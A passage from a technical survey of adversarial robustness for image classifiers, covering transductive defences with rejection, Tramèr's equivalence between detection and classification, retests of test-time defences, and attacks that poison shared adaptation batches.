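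This guarantee is much weaker than the one for small perturbations. For VC = 10 and n = 10,000, τ* is 17%, compared with 1.4% for the learner of Montasser and colleagues. Reducing τ* to 1% would take about 4.6 million training examples and as many test inputs. With 10,000 examples, a defender can guarantee at most 5% errors, but the limit on rejections then rises to 57%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes. Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 equally common kinds of input, of which at most one is positive, and the learner has 10,000 training examples. The attacker fills the batch evenly with 100 kinds that the learner has never seen, including the positive one. If the learner accepts them all as negative, it mislabels 1% of the batch. If it rejects them all, it rejects 1% of ordinary inputs. If it rejects only some of them, the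 error rate on the batch and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs still add up to 1%. Without an attacker, labelling everything negative would be wrong only 0.01% of the time.

The lower bound depends on the size of the training set or the batch, whichever is smaller, so a small batch weakens the guarantee however much training data the defender has. The learner also cannot do well if no classifier in the class is accurate. When the best classifier errs on 2% of both the training and the test data, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates will both stay below 5%.

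### A version that ignores the labels

URejectron, the unsupervised version, chooses what to reject without labels. In each round it searches for two classifiers, c and c′, that agree with each other on the training inputs but disagree on many of the test inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. Its limits on errors and rejections are the same as Rejectron's. The defender can train the main classifier separately and can use more than two classes. But the search is harder because it covers pairs of classifiers, and the algorithm may reject inputs that Rejectron would have labelled correctly.

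Goldwasser and colleagues tested a basic, one-round form of URejectron. It replaces the search for a pair with a discriminator, a model that learns to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejects any input that the discriminator clearly identifies as a test input. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half was capitals in one set and adversarial images in the other. To make the adversarial images, the attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to a single pixel.

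With a suitable threshold, this simple filter achieved a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters on both sets. SelectiveNet, an existing network that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% on the capitals but 76.8% on the repeated errors. Any other filter that ignores the batch would fail in the same way. However, the attacker did not try to avoid the discriminator, and thousands of near-identical images are easy to notice.

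### Traffic signs

Chen and colleagues tried the same one-round form with a deep network, ResNet-18, on photographs of ten kinds of German traffic sign. The network labelled 99.6% of normal validation images correctly. Each test batch was half normal images and half adversarial ones. When the adversarial images came from PGD at 8/255, which reduced the network's accuracy to 3.7%, URejectron filtered them out as intended.

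URejectron failed in two other tests. In the first, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which measured changes by Euclidean distance, reduced the network's accuracy to zero with images very similar to the originals. Many of these passed the filter and caused errors. In the second, the normal images were slightly brighter than the training images. The network still labelled 98.9% of them correctly, but URejectron rejected them all.

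The rejection of brightened images is consistent with the theorem, which limits rejections only for inputs from the training distribution. Brightened images come from a different distribution, so the learner can reject all of them without contradicting the theorem, even if the classifier would have labelled them correctly.

The images that passed the filter are also consistent with the theorem, because the experiment didn't run the algorithm it describes. That algorithm keeps searching until no pair of classifiers disagrees on many of the accepted inputs, whereas a single discriminator may miss a subtle change. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that separating training from test inputs is not enough on its own. Running the full search over deep networks wouldn't help much either, because so rich a class contains pairs that agree on the training images and disagree almost anywhere else.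 The algorithm could therefore reject most ordinary images. The limit on errors would still hold, but the limit on rejections would exceed 100%.

Palumbo and colleagues later attacked URejectron with a version of GMSA aimed at its discriminator. Accuracy fell to 72.1% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure came from the best threshold they found, at which the filter rejected nothing. At other thresholds, accuracy was close to zero.

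### The search for efficient abstention

Rejectron can also be computationally hard to run, even for simple classes of classifiers. Its artificial dataset gives test inputs labels that may contradict the training data, and finding the classifier with the fewest errors on contradictory data can be very hard. Theorists call the underlying learning task PQ learning. The training inputs come from a distribution P and the test inputs from any other distribution Q, and the learner must rarely err on Q and rarely reject inputs from P. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), all known PQ algorithms rely on subroutines that are computationally inefficient even for the most basic classes.

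*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) weakens the requirement on the subroutine by using "reliable" learning, which only has to handle one-sided label noise.

Another approach, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), lets the learner refuse the entire test set if it detects that the distribution has changed. There are efficient algorithms for this, but *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* criticises them for rejecting whole test sets because of a tiny shift. That would be a serious weakness under attack, since someone who altered a few inputs might prevent everyone else from getting a label. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) proves that a PQ learner can also be used for TDS learning when the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, so PQ learning is no easier than TDS learning. The paper leaves open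 whether its methods extend to PQ learning.

### Detection and classification

If the attacker is limited to small changes, a defender has a simpler reason to reject an input, its closeness to a decision boundary. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, worked out how much this can help a static model. He defines a classifier with a reject option as robust on an input if it labels the unaltered version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within the budget. He proved that such a classifier at budget ε is equivalent to an ordinary robust classifier at ε/2, if computing time is unlimited.

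The defender can turn an ordinary classifier into a selective one by rejecting a received input whenever some point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. The midpoint between the original and the received input is within ε/2 of both. If the ordinary classifier is robust at ε/2, it labels the midpoint correctly. The defender then rejects the received input if its label differs from the midpoint's, so any input it accepts has the correct label.

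For the opposite conversion, suppose that the selective classifier rejects a received input that is within ε/2 of the original. The defender searches within ε/2 of the received input for any point that the selective classifier accepts, and uses that point's label. The search always finds one, because the original is in range. The point it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

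If negatives lie at −1.4 and positives at +1.4, a threshold at 0 withstands any change smaller than 1.4. If the defender also rejects every input within ε/2 of the threshold, where ε is the attacker's budget, the same threshold withstands any budget below 2.8. Rejection doubles the budget the defender can withstand, but any further increase requires a more robust classifier.

For a neural network, both conversions require a search that is intractable in general, but they need no extra training data, and researchers have generally found that robustness is limited more by data than by computation. Tramèr therefore used the equivalence to check whether published results were plausible. For 12 of 14 detection methods, the reported results implied an ordinary classifier far more robust than any then known. For example, the claimed robust accuracy of one method on CIFAR-10 was 75% at a Euclidean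 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Most of the 14 methods had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

### Rejecting within a third of the budget

Palumbo and colleagues combined Tramèr's conversion with the transductive learner of Montasser and colleagues. Rejection lowered the budget at which a perfect classifier must exist from 2ε to 2ε/3.

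Their learner looks for a classifier h that is correct within ε/3 of every training example and satisfies a further condition around the test inputs. It then rejects any input within ε/3 of h's decision boundary. If such a perfect classifier exists, and the learner finds a suitable h, the error bound is the same as for the learner of Montasser and colleagues. An error now means either mislabelling an accepted input or rejecting an unaltered one. The proof looks at the point q that lies a third of the way from the original input to the received one:

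1. The point q is within ε/3 of the original, so it counts as an attack with a budget of ε/3. If h is constant within ε/3 of every such q, the earlier theorem applies at that smaller budget, and h labels nearly all of these points correctly.
2. The received input is at most 2ε/3 from q, so some point lies within ε/3 of both. It has the same label as q.
3. If h is also constant within ε/3 of the received input, that input has the correct label too. If not, the learner rejects it.

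The learner has no access to the original input, so it can't locate q. To be safe, it requires h to be constant around every possible q, which means everywhere within ε of the received input. There may be no such h, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.

This happens in the example with inputs at −1.4 and +1.4 if the budget is 1 and the attacker moves them to −0.4 and +0.4. No threshold can give correct labels near the training examples and also keep the label constant within 1 of each received input. Yet a threshold at 0 that rejects everything within ⅓ of it would have labelled every input correctly.

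The requirement also means that, in the cases the theorem covers, the learner never rejects any input in the batch. If h is constant within ε of every received input, none of those inputs lies within ε/3 of the boundary, where the learner would reject them.

The static learners of 2026 also improve on this result. A defender could run Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner for a budget of ε/2 and then apply Tramèr's conversion. This would give a static selective classifier for the full budget ε, with an error of order VC/n. It would require a perfect classifier only at ε/2, would have no gap of this kind, and wouldn't use the test batch.

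### The practical defence

Palumbo and colleagues used the theory to design a defence called TLDR, short for "transductive learning defense with rejection". It trains a new network with private randomness on the labelled data and the test batch, using the extended form of adversarial training that they also tested without rejection. It then runs PGD within a small radius of each test input and rejects the input if it finds a point that the network labels differently. The theory suggests a radius of ε/3, but they used ε/4 in the experiments, which is 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

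An ordinary attack is poorly suited to this defence, because it can stop just beyond the boundary, where the defender rejects. The attacker needs an image that the network mislabels and that is also far enough from the boundary for the defender to accept it. Palumbo and colleagues therefore designed a new loss for the attacker to maximise:

$$L_{\mathrm{REJ}}(z,y)=L_{\mathrm{CE}}(z,y)+\lambda'\,\lVert z-p(z)\rVert$$

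L_CE is the cross-entropy loss for the altered image z with true label y, and λ′ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. p(z) is the point within the rejection radius where the network comes closest to a tie between its two most probable classes. If the decision boundary passes close to z, p(z) is close too, so increasing the distance between z and p(z) moves z away from the boundary.

The attacker can also gain by leaving an image unaltered, since rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error. For each image, the attack compares the share of its earlier models that fail on the original with the share that fail on the altered version to estimate which would do more damage.

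The new loss combined with GMSA reduced TLDR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.9%, compared with 75.6% under transferred AutoAttack. GMSA with the ordinary cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 85.3% and was less effective than plain PGD, probably because many of the images that fooled several networks still lay close enough to a boundary for the defender to reject them.

The table compares TLDR with simpler defences on CIFAR-10, each under the strongest attack that Palumbo and colleagues tried on it.

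| Defence | Robust accuracy | Share of inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Static, adversarially trained | 44.8% | None |
| Static, with rejection | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| Retrained in secret without the batch, no rejection | 51.6% | None |
| Retrained in secret without the batch, with rejection | 72.5% | 17.9% |
| TLDR (retrained in secret with the batch, with rejection) | 73.9% | 20.8% |

Most of the gain comes from rejection, which added about 21 points to a network retrained without the batch. Training on the batch added another 1.4 points, but on MNIST it lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 96.7%. There is little sign that the defender learns anything useful from the test inputs, as was also the case without rejection.

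The figure for the static model with rejection is doubtful. When Palumbo and colleagues compared attack losses, they reported 45.8% for what they describe as the same kind of model under the same loss. If the lower figure is right, rejection alone adds almost nothing to a static network and works well only when the attacker can't see the model.

### What 73.9% means

Palumbo and colleagues compared TLDR's 73.9% with 66.6%, which they gave as the best result for a static classifier at the same budget. The static classifier's figure includes only the attacked images that it labelled correctly, whereas TLDR's also includes attacked images that it rejected. TLDR rejected 20.8% of the images, so the share that it labelled correctly could be as low as 53.1%. A rejection may be as good as a correct label if a person can check the rejected images, but it is of little use to a self-driving car that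 has to act on a road sign.

Tramèr's equivalence suggests a fairer comparison. When he wrote, the best static classifier trained without external data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. Adding the option to reject would turn it into a very slow selective classifier with the same robust accuracy at 8/255. Palumbo and colleagues note that TLDR stays below this figure, and take that as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. They call 79% a "theoretical upper bound", but the figure comes from the best classifier at the time, and a more robust one would raise it.

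Static classifiers have also improved. In April 2026, the leading entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, and the network behind the 66.6% figure had dropped to 11th place. The leading network therefore correctly labels almost as many attacked images as TLDR correctly labels or rejects. But it is far larger than TLDR's ResNet-20 and was trained with 300 million synthetic images, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the option to reject would help a network of that size.

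## Computing cost, attacks through a shared batch, and later test-time defences

TLDR and TADV train a new network for every batch. Most other test-time defences take only a few optimisation steps per input, but even those can make labelling hundreds of times slower. Updating a model on test inputs also allows a new attack, in which one person's hostile inputs can change the labels of everyone else's inputs in the same batch.

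### Nine defences retested

Croce and colleagues retested nine published defences that run an iterative procedure at test time. Seven alter the input before a static model labels it, and two alter how the model processes it. Unlike DANN, none trains a network on the whole batch. For each defence, they assembled an attack suited to its design and compared the result with that of the underlying static model. The table covers six of the nine, all on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

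| What the defence does | Labelling time, relative to the static model | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy when retested | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alters the image to raise the loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alters the image until a discriminator no longer detects an attack | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
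| Alters the image so that transformed copies of it have similar features | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters the image until two transformed copies get the same prediction | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The original papers overestimated robust accuracy in all nine cases. The first four defences in the table made a robust static model slightly worse. The largest gain was from zero to 33.7%, for a non-robust static model, and ordinary adversarial training does better than that.

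One defence missing from the table corrects a network's internal activations by gradient descent as it processes the image. Its designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because gradients through that optimisation were too hard to calculate. This is close to the argument that bilevel problems protect transductive defences. Croce and colleagues avoided the calculation by treating the finished corrections as constants and differentiating only the final pass through the network. At ε = 2/255, the defence scored 34.5% under a transfer attack, 9.5% under PGD with this approximation, and 5.6% under a stronger variant of PGD.

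The slowest defence in the table needed a different approximation. This defence cleans the image in several steps, so the attack averaged the gradients over the intermediate images to push every stage of the cleaning towards a wrong label. In the original tests, a single gradient step often fooled the defence more easily than full PGD did. That was already a sign that the PGD attack was failing, because PGD can do everything a single step can.

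Based on these cases, Croce and colleagues recommend transfer attacks, as well as attacks that use only the model's scores or labels and so don't rely on gradients that the defence could disrupt. Evaluators should also run a strong gradient attack on the complete defence. If the gradients vanish, they should try several stand-ins for the cleaning procedure, including ones that use its intermediate results. If the defence is random, they should average over its random choices or fix the seed. Finally, they should build an attack for the specific defence and check that it does more damage than the standard ones. In two of the original papers, the attacks built for the defence did less damage than the standard ones, which suggests that they were poor attacks.

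### What each side pays

The defender has to run the defence on every input, whether or not it is adversarial. The defence that raises the loss for all classes takes 20 gradient steps, so each input needs 41 passes through the network instead of one. An attacker only has to process the inputs it attacks, but must simulate the defence many times for each.

Croce and colleagues attacked this defence by running 50 steps for each of five wrong labels and averaging every gradient over four random draws. They saved computation by simulating only five of the defender's 20 steps. This comes to roughly 12,000 passes per image, about 300 times as many as the defender uses. The defender still does more computation in total if fewer than one input in 300 is adversarial.

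Some attacks need far less computation. The defence with the differential equation did worse than its static model under a transfer attack, in which the attacker never ran the defence. Attacking DANN with GMSA takes about as much computation as 20 training runs, while the defender needs one. The computation required may deter somebody who sends out millions of altered images and gains little from each, but it won't stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

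Whether a defender can accept the delay depends on the application. If a static model takes ten milliseconds per image, the slowest defence in the table takes about five seconds. That would be tolerable for sorting the previous day's uploads, or for scans that a doctor will read the next morning, but not for a self-driving car. Batching adds waiting time. If one input arrives per second, the first input in a batch of 200 waits more than three minutes before the defender can begin.

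Waiting for a batch to fill isn't a problem when the inputs already exist as a set, such as an archive. If one customer supplied the whole set, that customer can't use it to spoil anyone else's labels. A public service that pools inputs from strangers doesn't have this protection.

### How hostile inputs change other people's labels

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), a different group from the designers of RMC, showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that attackers can exploit updates like those of Tent, the method behind DENT. An attacker who adds a few images to a batch can make the adapted model mislabel other users' unaltered images.

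The attack can work through batch normalisation. A static network normalises each internal feature with a mean and standard deviation from the training data. Many adaptation methods use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the current batch instead, so a feature value z becomes

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a batch of 200 images includes 190 ordinary ones, whose values for one feature have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, normalisation leaves an image's value of 0.4 unchanged. If the attacker submits the other ten images, each with a value of 10, the batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4, so normalisation changes the 0.4 to −0.04. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next step, which removes the feature from that image. A real network has many normalisation layers, and the disturbance passes from each to the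 next.

The attack can also work through the weights, because entropy minimisation adjusts one set of weights for the whole batch. Take a model with two classes that labels an input positive if its score u is above zero, and let the update add the same shift b to every score. If p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the probability of the positive class, one gradient step of size η changes the shift by

$$\Delta b=\eta\cdot\text{average of }u\,p\,(1-p)$$

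Inputs with positive scores push b up and those with negative scores push it down, so in a balanced batch the effects cancel. If ten hostile inputs have a score of 1.5, each contributes 0.22 to the sum, and in a batch of 200 with η = 1 together they raise b by only 0.011. But if the model keeps its weights from batch to batch, as Tent does, ten such inputs in each of a hundred batches could raise b by about 1. Inputs with a score of 10 would have almost no effect, because their entropy is already close to zero, so the attacker does better with inputs about which the model is fairly uncertain.

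Wu and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as a bilevel problem, with the hostile images in the outer problem and the model's update in the inner one. They simplified it by assuming that the update leaves the weights unchanged, so only the normalisation depends on the batch. PGD can differentiate through the normalisation directly. The simplified attack worked as well as the full version or better, and the attacker no longer needed to know which adaptation method the defender used.

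They tested the attack on batches of 200 images from ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with blur, noise and other corruptions. The attacker picked one image at random and a wrong label for it. Ten hostile images in the batch produced that label in 93–99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 equivalent, ten hostile images succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and 40 succeeded in 83–93%. When the attacker instead targeted all the other images in the batch, 20 hostile images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images from 48% to 79% for a model that adapted only its normalisation.

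In these tests the hostile images could look like anything. Limiting the changes to 8/255 made them hard to notice, and an attack with 32 such images still almost always succeeded on ImageNet-C. The attacker can also hide the damage by adding a term to the loss that protects the rest of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, this kept the drop in accuracy on the other images to about two percentage points, while the attack on the chosen image still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

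A bound on the average error doesn't rule out this kind of attack. Montasser and colleagues' learner could still make more than a hundred errors on 10,000 inputs, and the theorem doesn't restrict whose inputs those are. DANN and RMC are also vulnerable, because in both, one input can affect the labels of others. If TADV ignores the batch, as it appears to, it doesn't have this weakness.

### Protecting the shared batch

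Wu and colleagues tried several countermeasures. One mixes the batch statistics with the training statistics, which the attacker can't change. In the example, suppose the training mean and standard deviation are 0 and 1. Giving the training mean and variance a weight of 60% produces a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. The image with a value of 0.4 is then normalised to 0.12, which is still positive. On ImageNet-C, the same weighting combined with an adversarially trained network reduced the success rate of 20 hostile images to about 20%. A larger weight made the model less accurate on corrupted images.

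Adversarial training alone lowered the success rate of attacks with eight hostile images by about 80 percentage points, but attacks with 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Using only training statistics in the last few layers helped further. None of these measures stopped an attacker who could add enough images.

Another proposal, MedBN, replaces the batch mean with a median, which a few extreme values hardly move. If the ordinary values in the example follow a bell curve, the ten hostile images shift the median by 0.07, compared with 0.5 for the mean. Using the median can't help if most of the batch is hostile. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* reports a test on art paintings in which an attacker altered every image. Tent's accuracy was 5.0% without MedBN and 4.6% with it.

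### Attackers who see only their own inputs

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected that the attacker in these experiments knows too much. Outsiders can't normally read the current weights of a model that keeps changing, or see what other people are submitting. Each candidate image they test on the live model may also update it or raise suspicion. For similar reasons, Su and colleagues rejected an earlier attack in which all the hostile inputs arrived before anyone else used the model.

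An attacker may know only the network's design and starting weights. Such an attacker can keep a private copy of the model and train it to match the live model's answers to the attacker's own inputs. One attack on Tent, computed on such a copy, raised the error rate on other people's CIFAR-10-C images to 54.1%, compared with 56.8% when computed with the live weights and 38.1% with the starting weights. Keeping the model's state hidden therefore gave the defender little protection, because the attacker could recover most of what it needed from the model's answers.

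The attacker also has to cause errors on images that only their owners can see. Su and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the model's internal features for the hostile images close to those for ordinary images, so that errors caused on the hostile images would carry over to the ordinary ones. Without this constraint, the attack raised the error rate only from 19.7% to 20.2%.

The attack has two versions. In one, the hostile images make the model uncertain among all the wrong labels, which causes large updates. In the other, they make it confidently wrong, which gets past a filter that ignores uncertain inputs. The damage varied greatly between adaptation methods. Tent's error rate rose to 73.9% under the first version, compared with 43.8% for a model that never adapted, on the same corrupted images. The error rates of CoTTA and ROID, two later methods that average their weights over time,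 stayed below 20% under every attack when the hostile inputs came at regular intervals.

Su and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overstated the danger. That seems right for CoTTA and ROID but not for Tent, which did much worse than a model without adaptation even against this weaker attacker. To find out what made the difference, they added protective measures to plain entropy minimisation one at a time:

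| Model | Error rate, confidently wrong images | Error rate, uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Entropy minimisation | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| … and ignoring uncertain inputs | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| … and requiring consistent predictions on transformed copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| … and averaging the weights over time | 20.2% | 19.8% |

With all three measures, the error rate was about the same as Tent's without an attack. These results may be too favourable, because neither attack was designed to get past the transformed copies or the averaging. Randomly restoring some of the original weights helped on its own but added nothing to the other three measures. DENT restores all the original weights before each batch, which prevents damage from building up over time, though hostile inputs can still affect others in the same batch.

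### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Several newer defences keep the model's weights fixed and change only how it handles each input. If such a defence is deterministic and keeps no state, it is a static classifier, by the same argument as for retraining on one input at a time. Evaluations should therefore attack the complete procedure.

The defence in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction, computes the network's features for each shifted copy, shifts the features back and averages them. This is meant to partly cancel the effects of an attacker's changes, which depend on the exact position of the pixels. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the defence raised accuracy under PGD with 100 steps from 46.4% to 55.2%. It kept most of this gain when its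 designers tested it against an attacker who knew all the shifts and computed gradients through every copy. Accuracy was then 52.4%, and the attack took eight times as long.

The real gain is probably smaller. Lao and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for the attacker who knew the shifts. When the attacker didn't know them, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.8% with the defence, compared with 44.1% for the static network alone. An informed attacker can use the same images, so the defence raises accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 5.7 points.

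*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) also leaves the weights unchanged. It protects CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. ATAC makes five copies of the image by flipping and rotating it, then measures how each copy's features differ from the original's. If the differences point in similar directions, ATAC treats the image as attacked and shifts its features along the average difference. Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, this raised average accuracy over 13 image datasets from 0.1% to 80.9%.

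As with RMC, that is higher than the accuracy on unaltered images (60.2% for ATAC), which should be impossible for true robust accuracy. Su and Balogh found that PGD had been moving the features directly away from the correct label, which gave the defence a direction to reverse. When they raised the attack budget to 127.5/255, accuracy averaged 88.7% across six datasets. An attacker with that budget could have turned every image the same grey, so the high score shows that PGD was failing.

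Su and Balogh also designed two attacks on the complete defence. One deliberately triggered the correction and searched for images that the model would still mislabel afterwards. It reduced average accuracy on six collections from 76.7% to 7.2%. They describe the remaining robustness as "nontrivial" and note that the attack is slow, taking about 0.65 seconds per image, while ATAC labels one in about 0.02 seconds.

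Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, alter the input and leave the weights fixed. They found that most attacks produce confident mistakes, the opposite of what DENT assumes. Their method, REAL, therefore changes the image first to make the model less certain and then to make it more certain again. REAL can be added to existing cleaning methods, including the one whose accuracy Croce and colleagues had reduced to 3.7%. Ma and colleagues list that method's lowest accuracy as 51.0%, the figure from before Croce and colleagues retested it, and report 58.3% with REAL.

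A single gradient step again did more damage than PGD or AutoAttack, the same warning sign that appeared in the original tests of the method REAL builds on. Ma and colleagues also tried two attacks that accounted for the whole design, one of them using BPDA, and concluded that REAL was effective. Given the underlying method's history, an independent test would be more convincing.

SAFER, the method in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, is added to Tent and similar methods, and it does update weights. For each image, it makes four randomly transformed copies, each with some fine detail removed. It compares the features of the original and the copies, drops the version that agrees least with the others, and combines the remaining predictions. Tent then updates the network using the combined prediction. Adding SAFER takes about five times the usual computation.

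The main tests used adversarial images computed on a separate model with a perturbation size of 8/255. When every image in the stream was adversarial, SAFER raised Tent's accuracy on art paintings from 5.0% to 71.7%. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack on the separate model made almost no difference. But when the attacker computed gradients through SAFER's own random transformations, accuracy for three versions of the method fell to 13–18% with one random draw per step and to 6–7% with eight.

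The paper therefore limits its claim to transfer attacks and leaves open the problem of attacks through the full adaptation process. But the attack that broke SAFER only had to average over the transformations, not compute gradients through the weight updates, so the bilevel part of the problem gave the defence little protection.
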